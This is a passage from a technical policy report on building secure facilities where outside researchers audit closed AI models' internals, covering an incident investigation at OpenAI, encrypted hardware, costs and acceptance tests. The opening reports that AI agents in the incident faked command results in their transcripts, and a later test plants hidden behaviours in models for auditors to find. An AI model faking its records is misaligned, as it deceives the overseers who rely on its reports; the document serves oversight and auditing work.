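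The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, many of them millions of tokens long, and a dump of more than 70,000 messages and files. They also spoke with nine researchers. They had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, but they could ask for more data, and the company supplied it several times. On the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. They received a broader set for the third visit, after pointing out gaps.

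The investigators could not query the main model involved in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not look at the model's activations, or change a detail of the situation to see whether the model still joined the attack. They had to infer its motives from what it had written.

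The transcripts were not entirely reliable, because the agents had learned to fake the results of commands in them. At least 96 contained such fakes. The investigators noticed only small tests, but they acknowledge that they might have missed more sophisticated fakes.

OpenAI gave the investigators free use of GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, without the filters that at first blocked material about hacking. They used about $400,000 worth in six days. OpenAI also raised their rate limit from 40 million tokens per minute to 180 million and then 400 million. Reading 400 million tokens per minute with the reference model would take at least 1,070 H100s at the assumed speed, though a service that caches repeated text would need fewer. A facility with 64 H100s could read at most 24 million tokens per minute, less than the investigators' initial limit.

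A developer can lend this much hardware for a few days because it already runs thousands of GPUs for its customers. That makes on-site work attractive for short, intensive projects. Even with that speed, the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers', and they found the agents' work hard to check.

According to The Decoder, METR thinks that for a thorough investigation, investigators should be able to run every model involved, reproduce its behaviour in similar situations, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they could also have models retrained without parts of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears. At OpenAI, investigators had the interviews and most of the transcripts, but not the main model or the training data. A secure facility that keeps an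 encrypted copy of each model under study, which replication also requires, could at least give investigators access to the main model.

The visit also depended entirely on OpenAI's goodwill. Goyal and colleagues point out that the incident did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53, because that law defines critical safety incidents narrowly. METR acknowledges that it did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. Still, an auditor who needs the company's permission for the next visit has a reason to be lenient. A facility run by someone else would reduce that pressure only if the developer had a binding obligation to bring its models there.

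### How encrypted hardware works

Ordinary encryption protects files on a disk or in transit, but a computer has to decrypt them to use them, and whoever controls the machine can then usually read them from memory. A hardware enclave is a processor mode that keeps memory encrypted while the program runs, so the machine's operator sees only scrambled data.

The owner of the weights needs proof that a remote machine is in this mode before sending anything to it, and attestation provides that proof. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* explains that each GPU contains a private signing key, which the manufacturer fuses into the chip and no software can read. The GPU uses this key to sign a report on its own state. A verification service checks that report, together with measurements from the main processor, against a list of known good values. If anyone has altered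 the software, the measurements won't match.

A test in which neither side trusts the other could then go as follows:

1. The developer and the auditor agree on a program that will load the model, run the test and produce the results. Both inspect it and record its digital fingerprint.
2. The developer uploads the weights in encrypted form, and the auditor does the same with the test questions. Neither sends a key yet.
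3. The machine starts in encrypted mode, and its chips sign a report on the hardware and the program.
4. Each side checks the report. If the fingerprint matches the agreed program, it sends its key directly to the enclave.
5. The enclave decrypts both files in protected memory, runs the test and releases only the agreed results.

Attestation shows which program is running, but people still have to judge whether that program is safe. If the agreed program returns unlimited activations, the auditor can reconstruct weights from them despite the encryption. Results leaving encrypted hardware therefore need the same limits and reviews as results leaving an air-gapped facility.

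The auditor also has to know that the developer supplied the right model. Attestation can confirm that the weights have a particular fingerprint, but not that customers use the same weights. The developer could address this by serving customers from attested hardware as well and publishing the fingerprint, so that anyone could check whether the audited and deployed weights match.

### A double-blind test of outputs

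In August 2026, Google announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary model of its class. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the test questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that a developer that sees the questions could train its next model on them, and an evaluator that receives the weights could leak them.

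OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a 2026 pilot that tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive model from 2025. OpenMined, a nonprofit, makes the software that managed the exchange. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, tested the model with unreleased questions from the benchmarking group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions. In 2024, Anthropic and the UK institute had run an earlier trial using only public material, including GPT-2, so the 2026 pilot was the first in which both sides had something to protect.

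The pilot covered only the model's answers, not its activations or gradients, so we learn little from it about whether researchers could do interpretability work in the same way. It does solve a problem for black-box testing, because auditors can reuse secret questions across models. Google also owned the cloud where the test ran and operated its hardware, so the secrecy of the questions depended on that hardware keeping Google out.

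### Interpretability in encrypted hardware

A separate test did involve a model's internals. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, ran GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200s in encrypted mode and recorded its activations with vLLM-Lens. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) gives the published figures. McCann-Sayles and Verma work at Tinfoil, the company that hosted the test, so they have a commercial interest in a good result.

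The paper reports that encryption slowed the model by 33–38% with the interpretability hooks attached, compared with 5–7% in normal serving. The timings in its table suggest that the range combines two models. GLM-5.1 was 33.4% slower with hooks and 6.7% slower in normal serving, and the timings seem to come from a second, unnamed model.

| Set-up | Without encryption | With encryption | Added by encryption |
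|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vLLM, replaying recorded GPU operations | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Plain vLLM, issuing each operation separately | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| vLLM-Lens, issuing each operation separately | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

The second row shows that the hooks themselves cause little of the slowdown. Encryption leaves the GPU's arithmetic and memory at nearly full speed but adds a delay each time the CPU sends the GPU an instruction. Generating a token normally takes hundreds of these instructions. vLLM can record the sequence and replay it with a single instruction, so the delay occurs only once per token. But vLLM-Lens has to turn replay off for its hooks to run.

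If encryption adds 10 microseconds to each instruction and each token takes 500 instructions, it adds 5 milliseconds to every token without replay and 10 microseconds with replay.

These percentages from Pour Demain compare encrypted with unencrypted hardware, with hooks in place on both. The 20% slowdown that vLLM-Lens's developers reported compares a model with hooks to one without, on unencrypted hardware. Adding the two figures together would therefore be misleading, and neither corrects the other.

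In the table, switching off the replay slowed the model much more than encryption did, making it about 3.6 times slower even on unencrypted hardware. The developers' figure was probably only 20% because they generated 1,000 replies on one GPU, so each instruction processed many texts at once. Tinfoil's timings look more like those of a few short requests, during which the GPU spends much of its time waiting for instructions. Researchers should expect a result closer to Tinfoil's when stepping through one conversation, and closer to the developers' when running a probe over thousands.

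Better software could remove much of the extra delay. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest switching off the replay only for layers with hooks. IBM's vLLM Hook already makes recording part of the replayed sequence, which should help even more. However, no one has published a test of it in encrypted mode.

Recording many layers may cause a different slowdown, because the activations have to cross the encrypted link between the GPU and the main processor. Nvidia names limited bandwidth on that link as the other main cause of slowdown from encryption. Researchers can reduce the traffic by running probes on the GPU and sending only the scores across the link.

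Speed is not a good reason to reject encrypted hardware, because a slowdown of a third is acceptable for most white-box work. The three lie-detection probes that took 1.2 GPU-hours on Kimi K2.5 would take about 1.6. In normal serving, Nvidia measured throughput losses of 1.0% to 7.5%, averaging about 4%, on a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters.

### The limits of encrypted hardware

Memory is a more serious constraint, because an encrypted group can contain at most eight GPUs on the B200 and B300 systems that Nvidia describes. Eight B300s have about 2.3 TB of memory, which is barely enough to run the reference model at 16 bits. LoRA training at that precision needs about 3.2 TB, and training every weight needs more than 16 TB. SphereLab's software trains adapters for models of this size on eight B200s, but it relies on 4-bit weights, and nobody has reported trying it in encrypted mode.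 Kimi K3 barely fits on eight B300s even at 4 bits.

This limit may not last. In January 2026, Nvidia announced that its Vera Rubin NVL72 system would extend the protection to a whole rack of 72 GPUs. Such a rack has about 20 TB of GPU memory, enough to train every weight of the reference model. A facility should not rely on one until researchers have tested it with interpretability or training software.

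Vulnerabilities to physical attacks are harder to fix. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that places a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's main processor and its memory. By watching the encrypted traffic, they extracted the keys that Intel processors use for attestation. On AMD processors, they extracted signing keys from software running in a protected virtual machine, but not the attestation key. Someone with an Intel attestation key can make an unprotected machine look protected, and the researchers showed this also undermines attestation for Nvidia's GPUs. Intel and AMD consider physical attacks of this kind outside the scope of their products' protections.

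The machine's operator has the best opportunity for such an attack and is also the party that encrypted hardware is meant to keep out. The auditor's questions are at risk if the developer runs the machine, and the weights are at risk if the auditor or a cloud company runs it. A guarded building with cameras and sealed servers reduces the danger for both sides, so encrypted hardware works better as an additional layer inside a secure facility than as a replacement for one.

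Mistakes in the surrounding software can also undo the protection. For example, many data centres manage their servers with Kubernetes, whose administrators may be able to read the contents of an encrypted virtual machine unless the set-up specifically prevents it.

The main missing piece is the software that researchers would use. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a controlled route for results and a standard interface that would expose activations and other signals without revealing the weights. It describes the encrypted hardware as ready for production, but the interface as a design that someone still has to build and test. Pour Demain's test covers a small part of this. Its proposed design also includes gradients for the inputs and analysis of which experts the model uses, and vLLM-Lens provides neither without changes.

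Exploratory research would also be slow, because every change to the code changes the program's fingerprint and both sides would have to approve the program again, much as they would under the SL5 draft's signing rules. An approved menu of operations would avoid most of these delays here too.

### The secure weight module

A stricter proposal would put the weights in hardware that software can't open. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders from industry, government and civil society to rank ways of improving AI security. Wider use of confidential computing came fourth for importance, and a "tamper-proof secure weight module" came eighth. The module would be a specialised, tamper-resistant device that protects weights from theft or misuse.

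Such a module could stop many of the attacks that worry developers, including some by people with physical access. The simplest design would accept text, run the model inside the device and return text. A narrower interface is easier to secure, but one that passes only text would make hooks impossible, because they have to read or change numbers in the middle of the computation. Gradients and fine-tuning would be impossible for the same reason.

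A module could include a few research functions, such as reading one layer, adding a steering vector and running a probe, each with a strict limit on the data it returns. The designers would have to include these functions from the start, because outsiders can't add a recording point to sealed hardware later. Safety researchers should therefore specify what they need while the module is still a proposal. If developers adopt a module without these functions, they will need to keep another copy of the weights on ordinary hardware in a secure facility for white-box research.

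The table compares the arrangements for a model the size of the reference model. "Possible" means the arrangement could support the method, but no published case has shown this on a closed model.

| Method | Remote interface | Developer's site | Encrypted hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries with secret test questions | Possible, but the developer can see the questions | Possible, but the developer can probably see the questions | Done with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
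| Probes and steering | Done on open models through NDIF | Possible, with the company's own tools | Recording done on GLM-5.1, an open model |
| Gradients and circuit tracing | Available on open models through NDIF | Possible | Possible, with software that still needs building |
| Training sparse autoencoders | Only if the developer runs the training | Possible | Possible for small ones |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Possible through a separate fine-tuning service | Possible | Very tight on eight GPUs |
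| Training every weight | Impractical | Possible if the developer lends over 200 GPUs | Too large for eight GPUs |
| Searching the training data | Possible, with limits on queries | Possible | Possible, without GPUs |
| Trying new code quickly | Only with supported operations | The best of the three | Slow, since both sides approve each change |
| Computing power | A share of a running model | Whatever the developer lends; up to 400 million tokens per minute at OpenAI | Usually one server with eight GPUs |

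## Planning the facility and testing that it works

Computing equipment for white-box research on the reference model could cost about $2 million or about $300 million, depending on which methods the facility has to support. A few servers are enough for recording, steering and small fine-tuning runs. Computing gradients for the whole training corpus takes a machine close in size to a national supercomputer.

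### Three sizes of facility

Most of the GPU counts so far are in H100s, but a facility buying hardware in late 2026 should consider H200s. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100 but has 76% more memory, and memory is the first constraint for most of this research. According to vendors' guides that IntuitionLabs compiled, a server with eight H100s costs $250,000 to $320,000, and one with eight H200s costs about 30% more, at $320,000 to $420,000.

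The smallest useful facility has 24 H200s in three servers. The reference model takes up one server at 4 bits, leaving two for a coding assistant and a judge, but takes up all three at 16 bits. LoRA training only just fits on the three servers, and nothing else can run at the same time.

A facility with 256 H200s can train every weight of the model using half of its GPUs, and one with 4,096 can also analyse the whole corpus. The times below are minimums for a job that has every GPU to itself.

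| Job | GPU-hours | 24 H200s | 256 H200s | 4,096 H200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder with 1 million features, one layer | 840 | 35 hours | 3 hours | 12 minutes |
| Gradients for 0.1% of the corpus | 2,000 | 3.5 days | 8 hours | 30 minutes |
| 360 fine-tuning attacks with LoRA, including tests | 7,200 | 13 days | 28 hours | 2 hours |
| Sparse autoencoders for all 61 layers | 31,500 | 8 weeks | 5 days | 8 hours |
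| Gradients for the whole corpus | 2 million | 9.5 years | 11 months | 20 days |
| Training every weight | Varies | Does not fit | Fits on 128 GPUs | Fits |

At the slower speeds that Goodfire measured on an H100, 256 GPUs would need 8 to 13 days for the full set of autoencoders, instead of 5 days. That is still practical within a visit of 20 working days. Computing gradients for the whole corpus would not be practical in that time, so a facility of this size would have to use samples or the much smaller data from the later stages of training.

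A facility rarely gives one job the whole machine. On a busy day, it might divide 256 H200s like this:

| Use | H200s |
|---|---|
| Training every weight of the reference model | 128 |
| The original model at 16 bits, for probes and steering | 24 |
| Two LoRA projects | 48 |
| Coding agents for twelve researchers | 16 |
| Judge, open test model and small graders | 24 |
| Spare servers | 16 |

The spare servers matter more behind an air gap, because repairs take longer there. Assuming 5% of GPUs fail each year, a facility with 256 loses about one a month. A job that needs all 128 of its GPUs stops when one fails, but it can restart on a spare server within the hour.

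### Storage and networking

The small facility needs about 50 TB of fast storage, with 20 TB for recordings and most of the rest for versions of the model. The middle size needs several hundred terabytes:

| Contents | Space |
|---|---|
| Training corpus and compressed search index | 86 TB |
| Activations from one layer, for training autoencoders | 115 TB |
| Ten checkpoints from full training runs | 140 TB |
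| Ten versions of the model at 16 bits | 20 TB |
| Working space for three teams | 60 TB |
| Total | 421 TB |

A petabyte would leave room for growth and some backups. Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer, has a main file system of 20.3 PiB that can write 1,980 GB per second, shared by 5,448 GPUs, according to Lockwood's *Isambard AI*. Scaled down to 256 GPUs, this is also about 1 PB, with a write speed of 93 GB per second. That speed is just enough to record every layer of the reference model while 16 H100s process text at full speed, which produces 87 GB per second.

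The largest facility needs 15 to 20 PB of storage, because compressed gradients for the whole corpus take up 8 PB and activations from all 61 layers take up 7 PB.

An ordinary network is enough for the small facility. Training every weight of a model requires the GPUs to exchange up to 2 TB of gradients at each step, so the larger facilities need fast links between all their servers, such as InfiniBand or the 200-gigabit Slingshot links in Isambard-AI.

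### What each size costs

The building and its power supply cost less than the GPUs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a large AI data centre costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Of that, $14 billion, or $14,000 per kilowatt, pays for everything except the computing hardware, including land, construction, and electrical and cooling equipment. At that rate, these costs come to about $140,000 for a server with eight H200s, which draws about 10 kW.

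The table adds 25% to the price of the servers for networking, storage and ordinary processors, which is a rough assumption. For electricity, it uses the average American industrial price of 9.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, from Wing VC's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?*

| | 24 H200s | 256 H200s | 4,096 H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU servers | $1.0–1.3 million | $10–13 million | $164–215 million |
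| Networking, storage, other processors | $0.2–0.3 million | $2.6–3.4 million | $41–54 million |
| Ordinary building, power and cooling equipment | $0.4 million | $4.5 million | $72 million |
| Total before security | $1.6–2.0 million | $17–21 million | $280–340 million |
| Electricity per year | $26,000–48,000 | $270,000–520,000 | $4.4–8.3 million |

The electricity cost is given as a range because it depends on the cooling. The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* reports that Isambard-AI's liquid cooling adds about 6% to the power the computer uses, compared with 90% to 100% for traditional air-cooled supercomputers. Even with the least efficient cooling, a facility with 256 GPUs spends only about 3% of the initial investment on electricity each year.

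These totals can be checked against the cost of Isambard-AI. *Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer comes online with new grid connection* (Spencer Jones, 2025) reports that it cost £225 million, or $302 million. That is about $55,000 for each of its Nvidia GH200 chips, which combine a GPU of the H200's generation with an ordinary processor. At that rate, 256 GPUs would cost $14 million and 4,096 would cost $227 million. The estimates in the table are somewhat higher, which is reasonable for a buyer without a national government's bargaining power.

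Each GH200 is worth around £25,000, according to the University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*, so the chips account for about 60% of the total, and a budget that covers only GPUs will fall well short.

Staff costs don't fall in proportion to the size of the machine. TechFinitive's *Six Isambard-AI supercomputer facts you need to know* puts Isambard-AI's running costs at roughly £75 million over five years, and the centre that runs it employs around 35 people. Scaling those running costs by GPU count gives only about £700,000 a year for a 256-GPU facility. But a secure facility also needs people to review code, check outgoing files and guard the building, roles that a public cluster mostly does without. Ten such employees would probably cost several times as much as the electricity.

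Researchers can do much of the preparation on a public cluster such as Isambard-AI, developing their methods on open models, if they can get time on it. Every call for access has been oversubscribed. The cluster has had close to 4,000 users in its first year, and developers are unlikely to put the weights of an unreleased model on a machine with that many users.

One or two racks of newer hardware can replace a room full of servers. A single Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, for example, has slightly more GPU memory than 256 H100s. Morgan Stanley estimates that each rack costs $7.8 million (Wccftech, *NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*), and Tom's Hardware reports prices of up to $8.8 million, including about $1 million of storage (*Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets*).

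A facility with two racks could use one for full fine-tuning and the other for everything else. The two racks would cost roughly $16 to $18 million, compared with $10 to $13 million for 256 H200s, but each of their GPUs is much faster than an H200. A fault that stops a whole rack would disable half the facility's compute. Wing VC estimates that a rack of this generation draws about 250 kW, so the pair needs around 500 kW and liquid cooling.

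### What a secure building adds

The SL5 draft standard bases its building rules on ICD 705, the American directive for SCIFs. Thiergart and colleagues would require every computer and terminal on the protected network to be in a "Red Zone", a closed shell of walls, floor and ceiling with no gaps. The main requirements are:

- Soundproofing, and no windows unless safety codes require them.
- Shielding against radio signals, filtered power lines, and no wireless devices. Attackers can otherwise work out what a computer is doing from its radio emissions or its use of power.
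- A small lobby with two interlocking doors at every entrance, so nobody can slip in behind someone else.
- Motion detectors, with guards who can respond within 5 minutes when sensitive material is out in the open, or 15 minutes when it is locked away.
- A second layer of shielding around the racks that hold the weights. It has to weaken signals by 100 decibels, which means reducing their power ten-billion-fold.

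Some of these rules affect the computers directly. A shielded rack has to let heat out while keeping signals in, which is difficult with servers that blow large amounts of air. Liquid cooling helps because pipes need smaller openings than airflow does. A server that holds the weights overnight probably counts as material in the open, so the five-minute response would apply at all hours.

At least two authorised people have to be present in a Red Zone at all times, and only people with the highest of the draft's five clearance levels may enter without an escort. A visiting researcher would normally need an escort, unless the facility completes the full vetting before the visit. Keeping the room open for 50 hours a week takes 100 hours of authorised staff time, or about three full-time employees once holidays are included. Opening on evenings and weekends requires more staff, and staying open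 around the clock takes at least nine.

The same rule applies to repairs. An engineer from the manufacturer needs a fully cleared escort throughout, and the facility has to log everything the engineer does. It makes sense to train the facility's own staff to replace GPUs, drives and cables, and to keep spare parts inside. The purchase contract should also let the facility destroy failed drives instead of returning them under warranty, since they may still hold part of the model.

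The draft gives no prices, and nobody has published the cost of an AI facility built to these rules. If the rules tripled the cost of the building, power and cooling, the middle facility would cost $26 to $30 million instead of $17 to $21 million. The increase for the small facility would probably be much larger than tripling implies, because entrances, alarms and guards cost about the same for 3 servers as for 32.

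Construction times are better documented. Supercomputers of Isambard-AI's size usually take three to five years from funding to operation, according to the University of Bristol, whereas Isambard-AI took less than two. The university's *Speed in every sense* (2025) describes an empty car park in June 2024 and a 5 MW site with 5,280 GPUs installed exactly a year later. National Grid laid the new power connection in three weeks, although a site without a substation nearby could wait far longer.

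The Bristol team saved time by using a modular data centre, which looks like four large shipping containers joined together. Sadaf Alam, the centre's chief technology officer, said in a talk that rented space was expensive and unavailable for cabinets that use hundreds of kilowatts, and that a new building would have taken too long and cost even more (Alam, 2024). The modules have no offices or toilets, so a secure facility would need a separate shielded room for visitors, and hardened, alarmed conduits to protect the cables between that room and the modules.

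The SL5 Task Force wants AI developers to be able to reach security level 5 (SL5) by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. A facility funded in early 2027 could open by the end of 2028 if it were built as quickly as Isambard-AI, or between 2030 and 2032 at the usual pace. The 2028 date is optimistic because Isambard-AI was not built to SL5 rules. Buyers should decide on the shielding, entrances and chip security features first, because these are hard to add later.

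### Closed models on isolated government systems

Governments already run closed AI models on classified networks, so developers will sometimes allow their weights to be kept in a secure facility run by someone else. This does not necessarily mean that people in the facility can study a model's internals.

Los Alamos National Laboratory shares Venado, the supercomputer that runs OpenAI's o3, with the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories. Neither Los Alamos nor Keating mentions users doing more than chatting with the model, such as reading its activations or changing its weights. The staff who run the machine may be technically able to do both, depending on how OpenAI installed the model and what the contract allows.

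The move to the classified network also cut off several research projects that had been using Venado. This was a major reason for ordering two new supercomputers, Mission and Vision. A facility that converts an existing cluster should expect the same problem and find other computers for its current users before the conversion.

The Pentagon's arrangements give users even less control. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only service in which the company runs its own safeguards and makes its security-cleared engineers available. OpenAI does not supply models without safety training, though researchers would want such models to measure dangerous abilities. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude reached the department's classified networks through platforms run by Palantir and Amazon Web Services.

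In May 2026, the Pentagon signed further agreements with companies including Google and Microsoft. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies, excluding Anthropic* (2026) reports that the agreements cover eight companies. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI on classified networks* (2026) reports that the companies will bring their AI to two kinds of classified network, one of which handles information up to the secret level. The coverage describes military uses of the models, not research on their internals.

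*Grounded, Governed, and Scalable* (Westlund, 2026) describes the most useful precedent for white-box research, which is the use of open models at Lawrence Livermore. Staff can query open models hosted on the laboratory's networks, including the classified one, and the computing centre helps them run models of their own. Someone who runs an open model has its weights and can attach any hook the software supports. Livermore offers leading commercial models only through outside services, for information that is sensitive but unclassified.

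| System | Models | Reported use | Access to weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venado, Los Alamos | OpenAI's o3 | Chat from desktop computers | None reported for users |
| Pentagon agreement with OpenAI | OpenAI's models, in the cloud | Questions and tasks, with OpenAI's safeguards | None reported |
| Pentagon networks, through Palantir and Amazon | Anthropic's Claude | Questions and tasks | None reported |
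| Pentagon agreements of May 2026 | Models from several companies | Military and office work | None reported |
| Lawrence Livermore | Open models | Queries, and running one's own models | Full access for models that users run themselves |

On the public evidence, a secure facility for white-box research would be the first to combine a closed model on an isolated network, as at Los Alamos, with researchers who can work on a model's internals, as at Livermore. Classified projects may involve deeper access that isn't public.

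### How quickly the facility goes out of date

The model is the first part of a secure facility to become outdated. OpenAI released GPT-5 in the same month that Los Alamos announced o3 was running on Venado. Because new models arrive every few months, the facility needs a standing process for bringing in weights. If it negotiates each delivery from scratch, it will mostly study models that the developer has already replaced.

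Model size is harder to keep up with. Moonshot AI's largest open model grew from 1 trillion parameters to 2.8 trillion, with Kimi K3, in about a year. The small facility has enough memory for Kimi K3 at 4 bits, but it has only 24 H200s, and Nvidia's published configuration uses 32. The middle facility can run the model at 16 bits and train adapters for it. Training every weight would take about 45 TB of memory, which exceeds the combined memory of 256 H200s, so staff would have to move part of the data into the servers' ordinary memory, as Applied Compute does. If models grew by the same factor again, the small facility couldn't run them, but the middle one could still record their activations and steer them.

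The hardware doesn't last long either. Keating reports that a supercomputer at Los Alamos used to last five to six years and now lasts three to five. Los Alamos built Venado in 2024 with Nvidia's GH200s, which were new at the time. By July 2026, the laboratory had chosen the Vera Rubin platform for its next two machines, according to the Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026).

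The largest AI data centres are growing much faster than this. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If this continued for four years, the record would rise more than a hundredfold. A research facility doesn't have to keep pace, because studying a model takes far less computation than training it. But methods that need more computation as the training data grows, such as attribution over the whole corpus, will become even less feasible.

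A developer may also change the chips or number formats it uses. H100s and H200s, for instance, have no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, so they convert 4-bit weights to a larger format during the calculation. Moving from Nvidia's GPUs to Google's TPUs causes more trouble, because the developer's engineers may have to convert each new model before visitors can use their usual tools. The access agreement should require several months' notice of such a change.

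The facility could reduce the risk by buying half its GPUs at the start and the rest two years later, when it knows how large models have become. It should install enough power and liquid cooling for the second stage from the beginning. Nvidia's GB300 racks already draw 120 kW each, according to RDP's *GB300 NVL72* (2026), and must have liquid cooling. Epoch AI estimates that liquid cooling adds 7% to 10% to construction costs, or up to $450,000 for the middle facility. Adding it later, inside a shielded room, would almost certainly cost more.

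### A separate building or a sealed section of the developer's data centre

A facility could use a sealed section of the data centre where the developer already runs the model, instead of equipping its own building. The section would have its own entrance, network and guards. Judged only on computing power and tools, this is usually the better option.

Borrowing GPUs from a developer is especially useful for rare, very large jobs. At the $2.50 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, computing gradients for the whole corpus would cost about $5 million. Buying 4,096 GPUs for the same job would cost at least $280 million, and most of them would be little used afterward. A developer with tens of thousands of GPUs could lend 4,096 for three weeks, provided it could bring them inside the sealed section. The training data is also likely to be nearby.

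A sealed section also avoids the work of converting the model. The hardware gets replaced whenever the developer upgrades, and engineers who know the system can fix problems the same day.

A separate building is better for comparing models from different developers. Researchers can study each model with the same GPUs, tools and tests, and have to learn only one system. With sealed sections, a team studying three companies' models may have to adapt its probes to three sets of private software. A separate building can also keep old versions of a model running for as long as anyone needs them, whereas a developer may want its GPUs back to serve customers.

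A mixed arrangement would probably serve researchers best. They would do probes, fine-tuning and most interpretability work at a separate facility with about 256 GPUs. Each access agreement would also give them the right to a few weeks of computing on the developer's site, which they would use only for jobs that the facility can't run.

### Acceptance tests

The facility should pass three tests before the first real visit. All three can use open models, so no developer has to risk its weights in an untested facility. The operator should also withhold part of the supplier's payment until the equipment passes the speed test.

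**Finding a planted behaviour.** Staff fine-tune several copies of a large open model, such as Kimi K2, giving some a hidden behaviour and the others harmless training. One team audits them on an ordinary cluster, and a second team of similar experience audits them inside the facility with the same tools and number of working days. The behaviour should be one that a white-box tool can detect, because otherwise the test can't show whether the hooks work.

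The facility fails the test if the inside team misses behaviours that the outside team found, or wrongly flags harmless copies much more often than the outside team does. It also fails if the inside team finds the behaviour but can't get the evidence through the release process. If neither team finds anything, the behaviour was too hard to detect, and staff should repeat the test with an easier one.

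With only two teams and a few models, the result depends heavily on luck. An AI agent can repeat the comparison on many smaller models, such as those from AuditBench. Suppose an agent succeeds 58% of the time outside the facility, the rate Sheshadri and colleagues reported for text completion. On 20 models, it should find 11 or 12 behaviours. The probability of finding five or fewer by chance is about 3 in 1,000, so a result that low inside the facility would almost certainly mean something there is broken.

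**Matching a published speed.** AISI's lie-detection evaluation of Kimi K2.5, which took 4.4 minutes on 16 H100s, is a convenient benchmark. The facility should run the same evaluation with the same settings and finish within about five and a half minutes, a margin of 25%. If the facility encrypts the GPUs' memory, it should allow about a third more time than that.

A run of ten minutes or more would be a clear failure. To find the cause, staff can repeat the evaluation with Gemma 3 27B on two GPUs, which took AISI two minutes. If the smaller model runs at normal speed, the problem is probably the network between servers or how the software has divided the large model. If both models are slow, staff should check the software versions, the CPUs and the disks.

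Staff should also run a training job on every GPU for three days, because five minutes of work won't reveal weak cooling. The cooling or power supply fails this part of the test if GPUs slow down as they heat up or if servers switch themselves off. This check is essential for shielded racks, because equipment that stayed cool at the supplier's site may overheat once it is sealed in.

**Timing a new researcher's first result.** The last test measures how well the software and the staff work. A researcher who has never seen the facility runs a simple experiment, such as comparing two lie-detection probes. The experiment should need at least one package that the facility doesn't yet have. The result is the time from the researcher's arrival until they have an approved chart outside the building.

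If the facility copies packages daily, the researcher should have a result by the fourth working day and the approved chart about two days later. Taking more than ten working days is a failure, because that is half of a 20-day visit. Another sign of failure is that the researcher finishes on time only because a staff member quietly installed the package or rewrote the script, since later visitors can't count on that help.

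The facility should log how long the researcher waits at each step. If a package took eight days to get through review and the GPU job took 20 minutes, the operator should pay for another reviewer before buying more GPUs.
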